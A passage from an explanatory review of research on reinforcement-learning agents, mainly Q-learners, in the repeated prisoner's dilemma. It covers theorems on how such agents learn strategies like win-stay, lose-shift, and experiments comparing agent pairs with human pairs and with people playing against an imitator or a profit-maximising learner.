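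2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy "lose-shift". The value of defecting after mutual cooperation now falls from 150, because the partner defects too. Eight rounds later it is 137.8, below the 140 for cooperating.
3. Both players now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. The value of doing so rises from 140 towards 160, so they have no reason to stop.

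The last row of the table has not changed. The players still defect after a mismatch, which makes the final strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

Lose-shift is not itself stable. When the partner cooperates after a mutual defection, an agent can gain 10 points by defecting, and the partner will defect in the next round either way. Kasberger and colleagues still found that some pairs of Q-learners ended training with this strategy.

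The path depends on optimistic starting values, which are higher than the agents' current behaviour can deliver. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection had started at 90 instead of 110, the value of defecting would have levelled off at 100 and the agents would have defected forever. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation had started at 120 instead of 140, the agents would have got stuck in lose-shift, because the value of defecting after mutual cooperation never falls below 125.7. The proof also requires the value of cooperating to start below an upper limit, which in this example is 125.7 after mutual defection and 160 after mutual cooperation. When the researchers simulated starting tables that broke one of their conditions, the agents did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

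Their first theorem covers agents that never explore. If both agents start with the always-defect strategy, have just defected and have suitably optimistic Q-values, they are certain to learn win-stay, lose-shift. The second theorem allows exploration. If α and ε are small enough, the agents become cooperative with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, in a time that grows in proportion to 1/α. This result is weaker than it sounds because lose-shift is classed as cooperative, even though two lose-shift players cooperate in only half of all rounds.

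The researchers also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of α and ε. Cooperation was more common when both were small, and no run produced cooperation at ε = 0.2. The payoffs were very favourable to cooperation, at T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. A player gained only 0.2 points by defecting against a cooperator, while mutual cooperation gave each player 1.6 points more than mutual defection. The threshold value of δ for win-stay, lose-shift was therefore 0.125, far below the 0.6 used in the simulations.

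This argument relies heavily on the shared table, which makes both players switch to cooperation in the same round. In the example, a player who switched alone would receive 12 points, and its new estimate for cooperating would be 12 + 0.75 × 120 = 102. This would lower its table entry for cooperating from 110 to 109.2, and it would soon go back to defecting. Players who share a table and never explore always make the same move, so they never experience a mismatch. Their readiness to punish a defector is left over from the always-defect table they started with, rather than learned.

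### Neural networks and separate tables

Bertrand and colleagues then replaced the table with a small neural network, a method called deep Q-learning. They could not set the network's starting values entry by entry, as they could with a table, so they first trained it against a partner that moved at random. This produces optimistic values. With the payoffs in the example, defecting against such a partner is worth 150 and cooperating once is worth 138.5, both well above the 100 from mutual defection.

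The network came out of this stage always defecting. It then played against itself for 10,000 training steps with δ = 0.8, while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It first learned to cooperate after rounds in which it alone had cooperated, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Around step 6,000 it started to punish defection again, which completed the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. The network reached the same strategy as the table but by a different path, so the theorems do not explain how it learned. The evidence consists of five runs with the same favourable payoffs.

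Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, gave each agent its own table with random starting values instead of a shared table. Their learning rule, Expected SARSA, is similar to Q-learning, but it uses an average of the next two entries that accounts for exploration, rather than the larger entry. The same three strategies were stable.

The researchers first removed chance from learning by making each update follow the average over all possible outcomes. Agents then reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40–50% of the starting values. Reaching even that share required both α and ε to be below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starting values led to always defect.

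When the researchers added randomness back, the share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%. The shares playing always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge agents from those two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. This is plausible for grim trigger, because one exploratory defection ends cooperation, which restarts only if both agents happen to cooperate in the same round.

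Two independent Q-learners can learn to cooperate without sharing anything, but it takes them many rounds. Agents that updated their tables after every round took about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while those that averaged their experience over batches of a few thousand rounds took about 100,000. These agents also gave heavy weight to future rewards, with δ at 0.98 or 0.99.

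### Cooperation without memory

Some Q-learners have a table with only two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. They have no memory of the last round, so they cannot play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or any other strategy that responds to a partner's last move. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found that such agents can still cooperate most of the time.

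In the game, two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each player gets R = 2g if both contribute and P = 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets S = g and the other gets T = 2 + g. The agents started with optimistic Q-values and used a learning rate of α = 0.05, a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and an exploration rate of ε = 0.1. They learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated for long stretches, interrupted by short spells of mutual defection.

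The cycle begins while both agents are cooperating. Each occasionally explores defection and receives T, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises. Eventually one agent prefers defecting, and the other soon does too. Both now receive P in most rounds, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Because they rarely try cooperating, their estimates for it stay close to the reward they got from mutual cooperation, and both agents soon prefer cooperating again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and show that it can also keep prices high when the agents are sellers.

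To analyse the cycle, they approximated learning as a smooth process in which both agents start with the same values. Cooperation can persist only if ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This limit is 0.18 at g = 1.2 and 0.67 at g = 1.8. Above it, the agents end up defecting whatever their starting values, while below it the outcome depends on those values. If they do cooperate, the formula predicts that with ε = 0.1 they prefer cooperating 86% of the time at g = 1.2 and 99% of the time at g = 1.8.

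This result requires out-of-date estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an algorithm learns to defect if it updates its estimates for both moves equally fast, for example because it can work out what the other move would have earned. Bertrand and colleagues regard the partial cooperation as an artefact of studying agents without memory. No threat of retaliation supports it, and the agents never settle into a state in which they clearly prefer to cooperate.

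In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about agents that had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Under the ε-greedy rule, as exploration becomes very rare, such agents always spend nearly all their time in mutual defection in the long run. Exploration by one agent at a time is enough to undo cooperation, but the agents can leave mutual defection only if both try cooperating in the same round. If each tries it once in 100 rounds, both try it together once in 10,000.

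The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Banchio and Mantegazza keep the exploration rate fixed and make the learning steps very small, whereas Dolgopolov keeps the learning rate fixed and lets exploration fall towards zero. A real program lies between these extremes, and its behaviour may depend on how long it runs.

Dolgopolov also analysed the logit rule, under which an agent explores a move less often the further its estimate lies below that of the better move. With this rule, the agents can cooperate in the long run, but only if 2(P − S) is less than R − P. With the payoffs 50, 40, 25 and 12, 2(P − S) is 26 and R − P is 15, so the agents defect at every learning rate. With Banchio and Mantegazza's payoffs at g = 1.8, the values are 0.4 and 1.6, and the agents cooperate if the learning rate α is 0.05 but defect if it is 0.01. When the learning rate is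 very low, one round of joint cooperation barely raises the estimates, so both agents must happen to cooperate at the same time in many rounds before they prefer cooperating.

### Conditions that make mutual defection likely

The payoffs explain much of the difference between studies. The table applies the two conditions to the textbook game, the game in Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, and the three games that Dal Bó and Fréchette gave to students. Win-stay, lose-shift cannot be stable if its threshold is 1 or more.

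| T, R, P, S | Threshold for win-stay, lose-shift | Can agents without memory cooperate in the long run under the logit rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 32, 25, 12 | 2.57 | No |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 | 0.67 | No |
| 50, 48, 25, 12 | 0.09 | No |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.13 | Yes, unless α is very low |

The clearest demonstrations of cooperation come from games like the one in the last row, where the temptation to defect is small. In the first row's game, grim trigger is the only stable strategy that could support cooperation, and exploration easily disrupts it, so mutual defection is likely even if the agents give future rewards a lot of weight.

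Frequent exploration makes the conditions stricter. By Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, the threshold in the second row rises from 0.67 without exploration to 0.84 if each agent picks a move at random in 10% of rounds. At 20%, the threshold exceeds 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable at any δ.

Even where cooperation is stable, agents may never reach it. They are likely to remain in mutual defection if their starting values for cooperating are low, because they then rarely choose it, or if training stops after a few thousand rounds. The effect of the learning rate is harder to predict, since a low rate helped the agents with one-round memory but led to defection in Dolgopolov's model. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps the outcomes for two players by learning rate and weight on future reward, and shows separate regions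 of high cooperation, low cooperation and complete defection. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions about Q-learning in general from a single setting of α and δ.

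## Q-learning pairs and human pairs in the same twelve games

Kasberger and colleagues compared pairs of Q-learning agents with pairs of people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The human pairs provide a baseline for judging whether the agents cooperate a lot or a little in the same game. The study did not include mixed pairs.

### How the researchers set up the comparison

T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 in every game. The twelve games combined three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four values of δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each game. Each agent had its own Q-table, and in the baseline version it remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15.

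The agents began by moving at random and explored less as training went on. The chance of exploring in round t was e^(−βt). In the baseline version, β was 0.000521, so this chance fell below 1% after about 8,800 rounds. In a version with heavy exploration, β was about fifty times smaller, and the chance took about 440,000 rounds to fall below 1%.

Training stopped once neither agent had changed any of its preferred moves for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then froze both agents and measured how often they cooperated.

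For eight of the games, the researchers used existing data on people, including Dal Bó and Fréchette's. For the other four, which combined R = 40 or 48 with δ = 0.9 or 0.95, they recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Participants played up to 15 matches in about two hours, each with a random partner from a group of ten. They earned four euros for taking part, plus one euro for every 40 points in one randomly chosen match.

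The study reports the share of individual choices that were cooperative, which can be higher than the mutual cooperation rate. With the baseline learning and exploration settings, both agents made the same move in about 90% of rounds, so their mutual cooperation rate was on average about 5 percentage points lower than their share of cooperative choices.

### Who cooperated more

The table gives cooperation rates in percent. Each gap is the rate for people minus the rate for agents, in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The third column shows whether δ is above the grim-trigger threshold, where cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium, and the risk threshold, where it becomes a good choice even for a player unsure of what the partner will do. These thresholds are 0.72 and 0.82 for R = 32, 0.40 and 0.61 for R = 40, and 0.08 and 0.39 for R = 48.

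| R | δ | Thresholds passed | People | Baseline agents | Gap | Agents with heavy exploration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | Neither | 8.2 | 0.0 | 8.2* | 0.0 | 8.2* |
| 32 | 0.75 | Grim trigger | 18.5 | 0.0 | 18.5* | 0.0 | 18.5* |
| 32 | 0.90 | Both | 36.4 | 9.0 | 27.5* | 0.0 | 36.4* |
| 32 | 0.95 | Both | 51.6 | 37.8 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 44.0* |
| 40 | 0.50 | Grim trigger | 20.8 | 0.0 | 20.8* | 0.0 | 20.8* |
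| 40 | 0.75 | Both | 59.6 | 0.4 | 59.3* | 0.0 | 59.6* |
| 40 | 0.90 | Both | 79.7 | 39.1 | 40.6 | 19.5 | 60.2* |
| 40 | 0.95 | Both | 82.5 | 55.4 | 27.2 | 84.7 | −2.2* |
| 48 | 0.50 | Both | 45.1 | 2.8 | 42.4* | 0.0 | 45.1* |
| 48 | 0.75 | Both | 68.2 | 31.1 | 37.1* | 27.0 | 41.2* |
| 48 | 0.90 | Both | 88.9 | 66.1 | 22.9 | 81.5 | 7.5 |
| 48 | 0.95 | Both | 87.8 | 60.0 | 27.8* | 91.4 | −3.5* |

People cooperated more than the baseline agents in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The largest gap was at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and agents 0.35%. That game is above both thresholds, and δ is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable, so the agents could have sustained cooperation but almost never learned to.

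A gap of 40.6 points is not significant while one of 2.2 points is, because the test compares the ranks of 1,000 agent pairs with those of only 6 to 11 groups of people per game. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, most agent pairs cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever, so many ranked above the human groups even though the agents' average was much lower. The size of each gap is more informative here than whether it has an asterisk.

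People cooperated in 8% of choices in the game below both thresholds, about 20% in the two games between the thresholds, and an average of 67% in the nine games above both. Baseline agents cooperated in 0%, 0% and 33% of choices, respectively. Passing both thresholds did not guarantee cooperation between agents, for example in the games with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 and with R = 48 and δ = 0.5.

Although their cooperation rates differ, people and agents respond to the same incentives. Across the twelve games, people's cooperation rates correlate at 0.87 with those of the baseline agents. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) reports correlations above 0.8 between data on people from many laboratory experiments and a different set of Q-learning pairs, which never stopped exploring. A researcher could therefore use Q-learning pairs to predict which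 of two games will produce more cooperation between people, but not how much cooperation there will be.

### More exploration and longer memory

Heavy exploration made the agents more cooperative in the most favourable games and less cooperative elsewhere. At R = 40, it raised their cooperation rate from 55% to 85% when δ was 0.95, but lowered it from 39% to 20% when δ was 0.9. The agents cooperated slightly more than people in only two games, those with δ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48.

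Agents that explored heavily and remembered two rounds cooperated even more, in 97% of choices at R = 40 and δ = 0.95, and in nearly all choices at R = 48 when δ was 0.9 or 0.95. People still cooperated more than these agents in the other nine games.

Kasberger and colleagues tried 75 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory. For every combination, people's average cooperation rate over the twelve games was between 20 and 50 percentage points higher than the agents', and people cooperated more than the agents in at least three-quarters of the games.

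In a 2024 version of the study, Kasberger and colleagues wrote that they had found no clear answer to whether human pairs or Q-learning pairs cooperate more. In the 2026 version, they conclude that human pairs tend to cooperate more. This fairly summarises most of the games, but not those most favourable to cooperation.

### How people and agents cooperate

The researchers could read an agent's strategy directly from its Q-table. For people, they estimated the mix of strategies that best fit the observed moves, assuming that each person followed one strategy from a list and occasionally departed from it at random.

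The table gives the percentage of players using each strategy in the four games that the 240 participants played. For people, the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger columns include variants that wait for more than one defection before retaliating or that retaliate for longer. "Lose-shift", which Kasberger and colleagues call "win-shift, lose-shift", cooperates only after both players have defected.

| R | δ | Players | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Lose-shift | Always cooperate | Always defect |
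|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | People | 53 | 30 | under 5 | under 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.90 | Baseline agents | 7 | 0 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 43 |
| 40 | 0.95 | People | 83 | 12 | under 5 | under 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.95 | Baseline agents | 19 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 23 |
| 48 | 0.90 | People | 69 | 17 | under 5 | under 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.90 | Baseline agents | 8 | 0 | 15 | 56 | 11 | 3 |
| 48 | 0.95 | People | 44 | 49 | under 5 | under 5 | 0 | 3 |
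| 48 | 0.95 | Baseline agents | 6 | 0 | 10 | 64 | 7 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, with their variants, account for 83% to 95% of people's strategies. None of the baseline agents learned grim trigger. At R = 48, more than half of them learned lose-shift.

At R = 48, two lose-shift agents each average 36.5 points a round instead of 48, because they cooperate only every other round. The agents' cooperation rate at R = 48 fell from 66% to 60% as δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95 because lose-shift became more common.

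Lose-shift persists partly because the agents stop exploring. At R = 48, an agent would gain 2 points by defecting when its lose-shift partner returns to cooperation, but an agent that rarely explores may have poor estimates of what happens after that. With more exploration, lose-shift became less common, and win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy in these four games combined.

Heavy exploration had the opposite effect at R = 32. With δ = 0.95, 92% of the heavily exploring agents learned to always defect. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium in this game at any δ, because it would require a δ of at least 2.57 and δ cannot exceed 1. Kasberger and colleagues mistakenly write that the agents defected even though it is an equilibrium.

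The contrast between people and agents may be less sharp in other settings. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* found that some people who played many rounds with the same partner played in ways resembling tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, though not consistently. Long before the work on Q-learning, Nowak and Sigmund reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful in simulated evolution, where strategies mutated and the more successful ones spread.

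### Changing partners during training

In the main experiment, each agent trained with a single partner in one unbroken match, while people changed partners after every match. The researchers therefore ran two more simulations with the baseline settings.

They first kept the same two agents together but divided their training into matches of random length, as in the laboratory. Cooperation rates were similar to those in the main experiment, and the agents still cooperated mainly through the strategies lose-shift and win-stay, lose-shift.

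They then trained agents in groups of ten, with a new random partner for each match, which is closer to what people experienced. This sharply reduced cooperation, to below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Lose-shift disappeared, and the agents that cooperated mostly used grim trigger.

A likely reason is that two agents can learn lose-shift only if both start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time, which is less likely when agents keep changing partners. The groups also trained for longer, because all ten agents had to settle on a strategy before training could stop, and the researchers did not separate the effect of longer training from the effect of changing partners.

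The difference in matching therefore does not explain why people cooperated more. The gap widened when the agents trained under conditions more like those in the laboratory. But matching does affect how the strategies compare. Agents that changed partners used one of the two main human strategies, although they still rarely learned tit-for-tat.

### Unequal experience

The agents trained for at least 100 million rounds, while people had about two hours. These figures exaggerate the difference in learning, because most of the agents' rounds served only to confirm that their preferred moves had stopped changing. Even so, the baseline agents had far more practice at the game than any participant.

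The agents' cooperation rates exclude training, whereas people's rates include their first attempts. The table shows people's cooperation rates in their first and last matches in the four new games, in percent.

| R | δ | People, first match | People, last match | Baseline agents | Agents with heavy exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 73 | 86 | 39 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 69 | 93 | 55 | 85 |
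| 48 | 0.90 | 73 | 99 | 66 | 81 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 68 | 93 | 60 | 91 |

People cooperated more in their first match than fully trained baseline agents did. By their last match, they also cooperated more than the heavily exploring agents with one-round memory, including in the two games where those agents exceeded people's overall average. Heavily exploring agents with two-round memory still cooperated more than people at δ = 0.95, with rates of 97% and 100% against people's 93%.

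Experience can also reduce the gap. At R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated in 21% of choices in the earliest matches but in about 6% in matches that began after about 110 rounds. Much of the small gap in this game may reflect beginners who had not yet learned to defect. In the games between the two thresholds, people's cooperation fell at first from about 24% to 14% but had returned to about 23% in those later matches.

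Kasberger and colleagues note that people learn to cooperate throughout their lives and can interpret each other's intentions, while an agent begins with a table of arbitrary numbers. The study therefore compares how people and agents behave in these games, but not how efficiently they learn from the same amount of experience.

### What would happen if a person met one of these agents

The study provides no data on mixed pairs, but the strategies it found are precise enough to work out what some mixed pairs would do. The results below are derived from those strategies, not observed, and assume that the agent has stopped learning and the person follows a fixed strategy.

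Suppose that R = 40, the agent plays win-stay, lose-shift, and the person plays tit-for-tat. Both start by cooperating and keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake. In the table, the agent defects by mistake in round 1.

| Round | Agent | Person | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 50 | 12 |
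| 2 | defects | defects | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 12 | 50 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 50 | 12 |

Round 4 has the same outcome as round 1, so rounds 1 to 3 repeat until someone makes another mistake. Each player averages (50 + 25 + 12)/3 = 29 points a round instead of 40, and they never cooperate in the same round. The same cycle follows if the person makes the mistake.

Two win-stay, lose-shift agents would recover in two rounds, because both cooperate after mutual defection. A tit-for-tat partner defects again after mutual defection, just as the agent returns to cooperation.

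The next table compares several pairs after a single mistake by the first player listed. The payoffs are long-run averages per round. Tit-for-two-tats is a form of tit-for-tat that defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds.

| Pair | What happens after the mistake | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two win-stay, lose-shift agents | Mutual cooperation resumes | 40 | 40 |
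| Two tit-for-tat people | They take turns defecting | 31 | 31 |
| Two grim-trigger people | Both always defect | 25 | 25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift agent and tit-for-tat person | A three-round cycle | 29 | 29 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift agent and grim-trigger person | The person always defects and the agent cooperates every second round | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift agent and tit-for-two-tats person | A four-round cycle in which the agent defects three times | 34.25 | 24.75 |

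In the last row, a person who ignores the first defection lets the agent earn 50 points again, so the agent defects once more. This matters because between 43% and 63% of the participants in the four new games used strategies that overlook a single defection.

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives cooperation rates for pairs of players who use the same strategy and rarely make mistakes. The rate approaches 100% for win-stay, lose-shift; 50% for tit-for-tat and lose-shift; and zero for grim trigger. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak draw the same contrast in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (2007), where they describe the ability to correct mistakes as an advantage of win-stay, lose-shift. The derivation shows that this advantage can disappear when the partner uses a different strategy.

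At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, Kasberger and colleagues estimate that people departed from their strategy in about 2% of rounds. At that rate, about 29% of matches would include at least one mistake by the person, even if the agent made none. Some of these departures may be deliberate, and a deliberate one could also end the cycle. If a person playing tit-for-tat cooperates once after mutual defection, the agent cooperates too, and mutual cooperation resumes. The person gives up 10 points in that round and then earns 40 a round instead of an average of 29. Only an experiment with mixed pairs could show how often people would do this.

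A lose-shift agent would be harder to cooperate with, because it defects after every round of mutual cooperation. Paired with a person playing tit-for-tat, it would enter the same three-round cycle at the start of the match, even if neither made a mistake. The person could not make mutual cooperation last longer than one round with any strategy, and would earn the most by always defecting. At R = 48, this applies to 56% of the baseline agents when δ is 0.9 and 64% when it is 0.95, but it would not apply to the agents that changed partners during training.

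## An agent trained to profit from people, tested with people and with its copy

A learning agent rarely gets enough matches with people to learn from them, so Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, built a program that imitates people and trained a reinforcement-learning agent against it. They then observed people playing the same game, either with the trained agent or with each other. They also simulated pairs of agents but report little about them. The University of Würzburg lists a later version, *Cooperation and Predictability in Human-Algorithm Interaction*, as under revision for the *RAND Journal of Economics*.

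### The experiment

The researchers recruited 1,847 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 1,000 points were worth £1. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which put the grim-trigger threshold at 0.375 and the risk threshold at 0.583. Each participant played ten matches with δ fixed at 0.40, 0.55 or 0.85. Matches at these values last 1.7, 2.2 and 6.7 rounds on average. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at all three values, but only 0.85 is above the risk threshold.

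Each participant faced only one kind of partner. In the human pairs, 922 people played each other and changed partners after every match. Another 456 people played the imitator, and 469 played the reinforcement learner. Before the first match, the researchers told participants whether they would face a person, a program that mimics human behaviour or a program that maximises its profit. Sessions took 15 to 25 minutes. Because there were no practice rounds, the main results exclude the first three matches.

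### How the two programs choose their moves

At the start of each match, the imitator picks one person at random from the human pairs with the same δ and copies that person throughout. In each round, it looks up what the person did after exactly the same sequence of moves. If the person cooperated on three of four such occasions, the imitator cooperates with 75% probability. If the person never faced that sequence, the imitator uses the person's choices after the same last-round outcome. If there are none, it uses everyone's choices after that outcome. The imitator has no goal and does not learn. Because it copies one person at a time, it may cooperate steadily in one match and usually defect in the next.

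The learner has a table of 17 situations. One is the first round, and the other 16 combine the four possible outcomes of the first round with the four of the previous round. The learner can therefore tell a partner who opened with cooperation from one who opened with defection, which an agent that remembers only the previous round cannot do. The researchers tried tables with up to 65 situations and kept the one with which the learner earned the most against the imitator.

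To estimate the value of each move in each situation, the learner used Expected SARSA, the variant of Q-learning that Barfuss and Meylahn also studied. In situation s, it cooperated with probability

e^(γQ(s, C)) / (e^(γQ(s, C)) + e^(γQ(s, D))),

where Q(s, C) and Q(s, D) are its estimates for cooperating and defecting. Training began with γ = 0, which makes every move a coin toss. After 100 matches the researchers began to raise γ, so the learner chose the move with the higher estimate more and more reliably. After 1,000 matches they also began to lower the learning rate. They treated training as complete once no probability of cooperating differed by more than one in a million from its value 100 matches earlier.

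The imitator's behaviour stayed the same throughout training, so the learner did not have to adapt to a partner that was also learning, as two agents trained together must. The learner did not train further during the experiment.

### Why the learner opened with cooperation only at 0.85

The learner always cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.85 and never at 0.40 or 0.55, as the risk threshold predicts. This surprised the researchers because the learner had no information about the theory and had trained against an imitator as erratic as people are.

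A rough calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose the learner and every partner each play either grim trigger or always defect. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger loses the learner 40 points against a defector and gains it (80δ − 30)/(1 − δ) points over the whole match against a grim-trigger partner. The table compares the share of partners who would have to be cooperative for grim trigger to be worthwhile with the share of people who opened with cooperation in human pairs.

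| δ | Gain if the partner plays grim trigger | Loss if the partner always defects | Share of cooperative partners needed | People who opened with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 40 | 92% | 41% |
| 0.55 | 31 | 40 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.85 | 253 | 40 | 14% | 77% |

The two shares are close at δ = 0.55, so if slightly more people had opened with cooperation, the learner might have earned more by doing the same, even though 0.55 is below the risk threshold. The threshold assumes that half of all partners are cooperative, and the true shares happened to lead to the same decision at all three values of δ. Blonski and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that profit-maximising learners follow the threshold in general.

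The training partner probably mattered too. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learning agents trained with each other and almost never cooperated in some games above both thresholds. An agent that trains against human-like play meets many cooperative partners from the start, so it can soon learn that cooperation raises its payoff. But the two studies used different games and algorithms, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training partner.

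### What the imitator separates

People opened with cooperation most often when the partner was a person and least often when it was the learner. The table gives the percentage of matches in which they did so.

| δ | Partner is a person | Partner is the imitator | Partner is the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 53 | 30 | 8 |
| Both values below the threshold | 47 | 28 | 9 |
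| 0.85 | 77 | 65 | 57 |

Testing only people and the learner would not have shown whether participants were reacting to a machine or to the way this machine played. The researchers could separate the two explanations by using the imitator, which opens with cooperation about as often as people do. People still cooperated less with the imitator than with each other, by 15, 23 and 11 percentage points at the three values of δ, because they knew that their partner was a program.

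People cooperated less with the learner than with the imitator, by 16, 22 and 8 points, although both are programs. These differences reflect how the learner played and how the researchers described it, since people may be wary of a program if they know that it maximises its profit. The researchers report a significant difference between the two programs only below the risk threshold.

The imitator copies people more accurately in the first round than in later ones. In long matches it often has only the previous round to base its choice on, so it imitates a person who retaliates after two defections in a row by retaliating at random.

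People's reluctance to cooperate with programs may come partly from the payment rules. The programs' earnings stayed in the research budget, and the instructions did not mention them. This probably matters, because in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), people shared money with a machine in 14% of cases when they knew nothing about its earnings and in 24% when another participant received them. People might therefore cooperate more with a program that earns money for someone.

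The gaps in cooperation between partner types widened with experience. In the first match, more than half of the participants opened with cooperation whatever kind of partner they had. At the two lower values of δ, cooperation with the learner fell sharply in the second match and was close to zero by the tenth. People had learned that it never cooperated first, and they could not teach it to do so because it was frozen.

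Human pairs cooperated unusually often at the lower values of δ, in 37% of choices at δ = 0.40 and 46% at 0.55 across all rounds. These rates are far above the average that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found in games between the two thresholds. Blonski and colleagues suggest that their online participants had less formal training than the students in most laboratory experiments. Human pairs in a student sample might therefore cooperate less below the threshold, which would make the gaps between human and mixed pairs smaller.

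### Who exploited whom

The researchers report the following average payoffs per round.

| δ | Each person in a human pair | Person with the imitator | Imitator | Person with the learner | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 46.2 | 37.1 | 47.2 |
| 0.55 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 47.1 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| 0.85 | 69.6 | 66.3 | 63.4 | 87.4 | 56.1 |

Below the risk threshold, the learner exploited people who tried to cooperate. At δ = 0.85, people earned 87 points a round and the learner earned 56. Their combined 143 points were slightly more than the 139 earned by human pairs.

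These averages are enough to calculate how often each player exploited the other. Both players earn the same when they make the same move, and a lone defector earns 120 points more than its partner. At δ = 0.85, people earned 31.25 points a round more than the learner. The share of rounds in which only the learner cooperated was therefore 31.25/120, or 26 percentage points, higher than the share in which only the person did. The person's cooperation rate and average payoff then determine the remaining shares. The table gives each share as a percentage of all rounds.

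| δ | Partner | Both cooperate | Only the person cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Person | 23 | 14 | 14 | 49 |
| 0.40 | Imitator | 12 | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| 0.40 | Learner | 0 | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.55 | Person | 30 | 16 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.55 | Imitator | 16 | 12 | 26 | 46 |
| 0.55 | Learner | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 93.5 |
| 0.85 | Person | 54 | 6 | 6 | 34 |
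| 0.85 | Imitator | 43 | 7 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.85 | Learner | 51 | 3 | 29 | 17 |

The shares are approximate, because an error of 0.1 points in the average payoffs would change some of them by about one percentage point.

At δ = 0.85, people defected in 37% of the rounds in which the learner cooperated, compared with 19% for the imitator and 10% in human pairs. People may have few scruples about exploiting a machine, but the learner was also easy to exploit. A tit-for-tat player can fall behind its partner by at most 120 points over a match, because after one defection it defects until the partner has cooperated alone in return. Over an average match of 6.7 rounds, that is 18 points a round. The learner fell behind by 31 points a round, so it must have kept cooperating with some people who had defected. People might also have exploited an equally forgiving person, but the experiment did not test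 this.

The imitator provides better evidence about attitudes toward machines. At the two lower values of δ, people defected in about two-thirds of the rounds in which the imitator cooperated, but in less than 40% of the rounds in which a human partner cooperated. People also earned slightly more with the imitator than with each other.

Being forgiving was consistent with the learner's training, which aimed to maximise its own earnings, whatever its partner earned. In simulated matches at δ = 0.85, the learner earned more against the imitator than a second imitator did, although the imitator paired with the learner earned even more. Forgiving a defection may have increased the learner's earnings because the people whom the imitator copied often returned to cooperation.

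But those people knew they were playing other people, whereas the participants who met the learner knew it was a program and cooperated less. Its policy suited them poorly, so it earned 7 points a round less than the imitator at δ = 0.85, less at 0.55, and only one point more at 0.40. An agent that had kept learning might have become less forgiving.

After their main analysis, the researchers discarded matches that no equilibrium could produce, such as those in which a player earned too little for its strategy to make sense. At δ = 0.85, this raised first-round cooperation with the learner from 57% to 66%, the same as with the imitator but still below the 78% for human pairs. The lower cooperation with the learner at this δ may therefore come largely from matches in which people took advantage of it.

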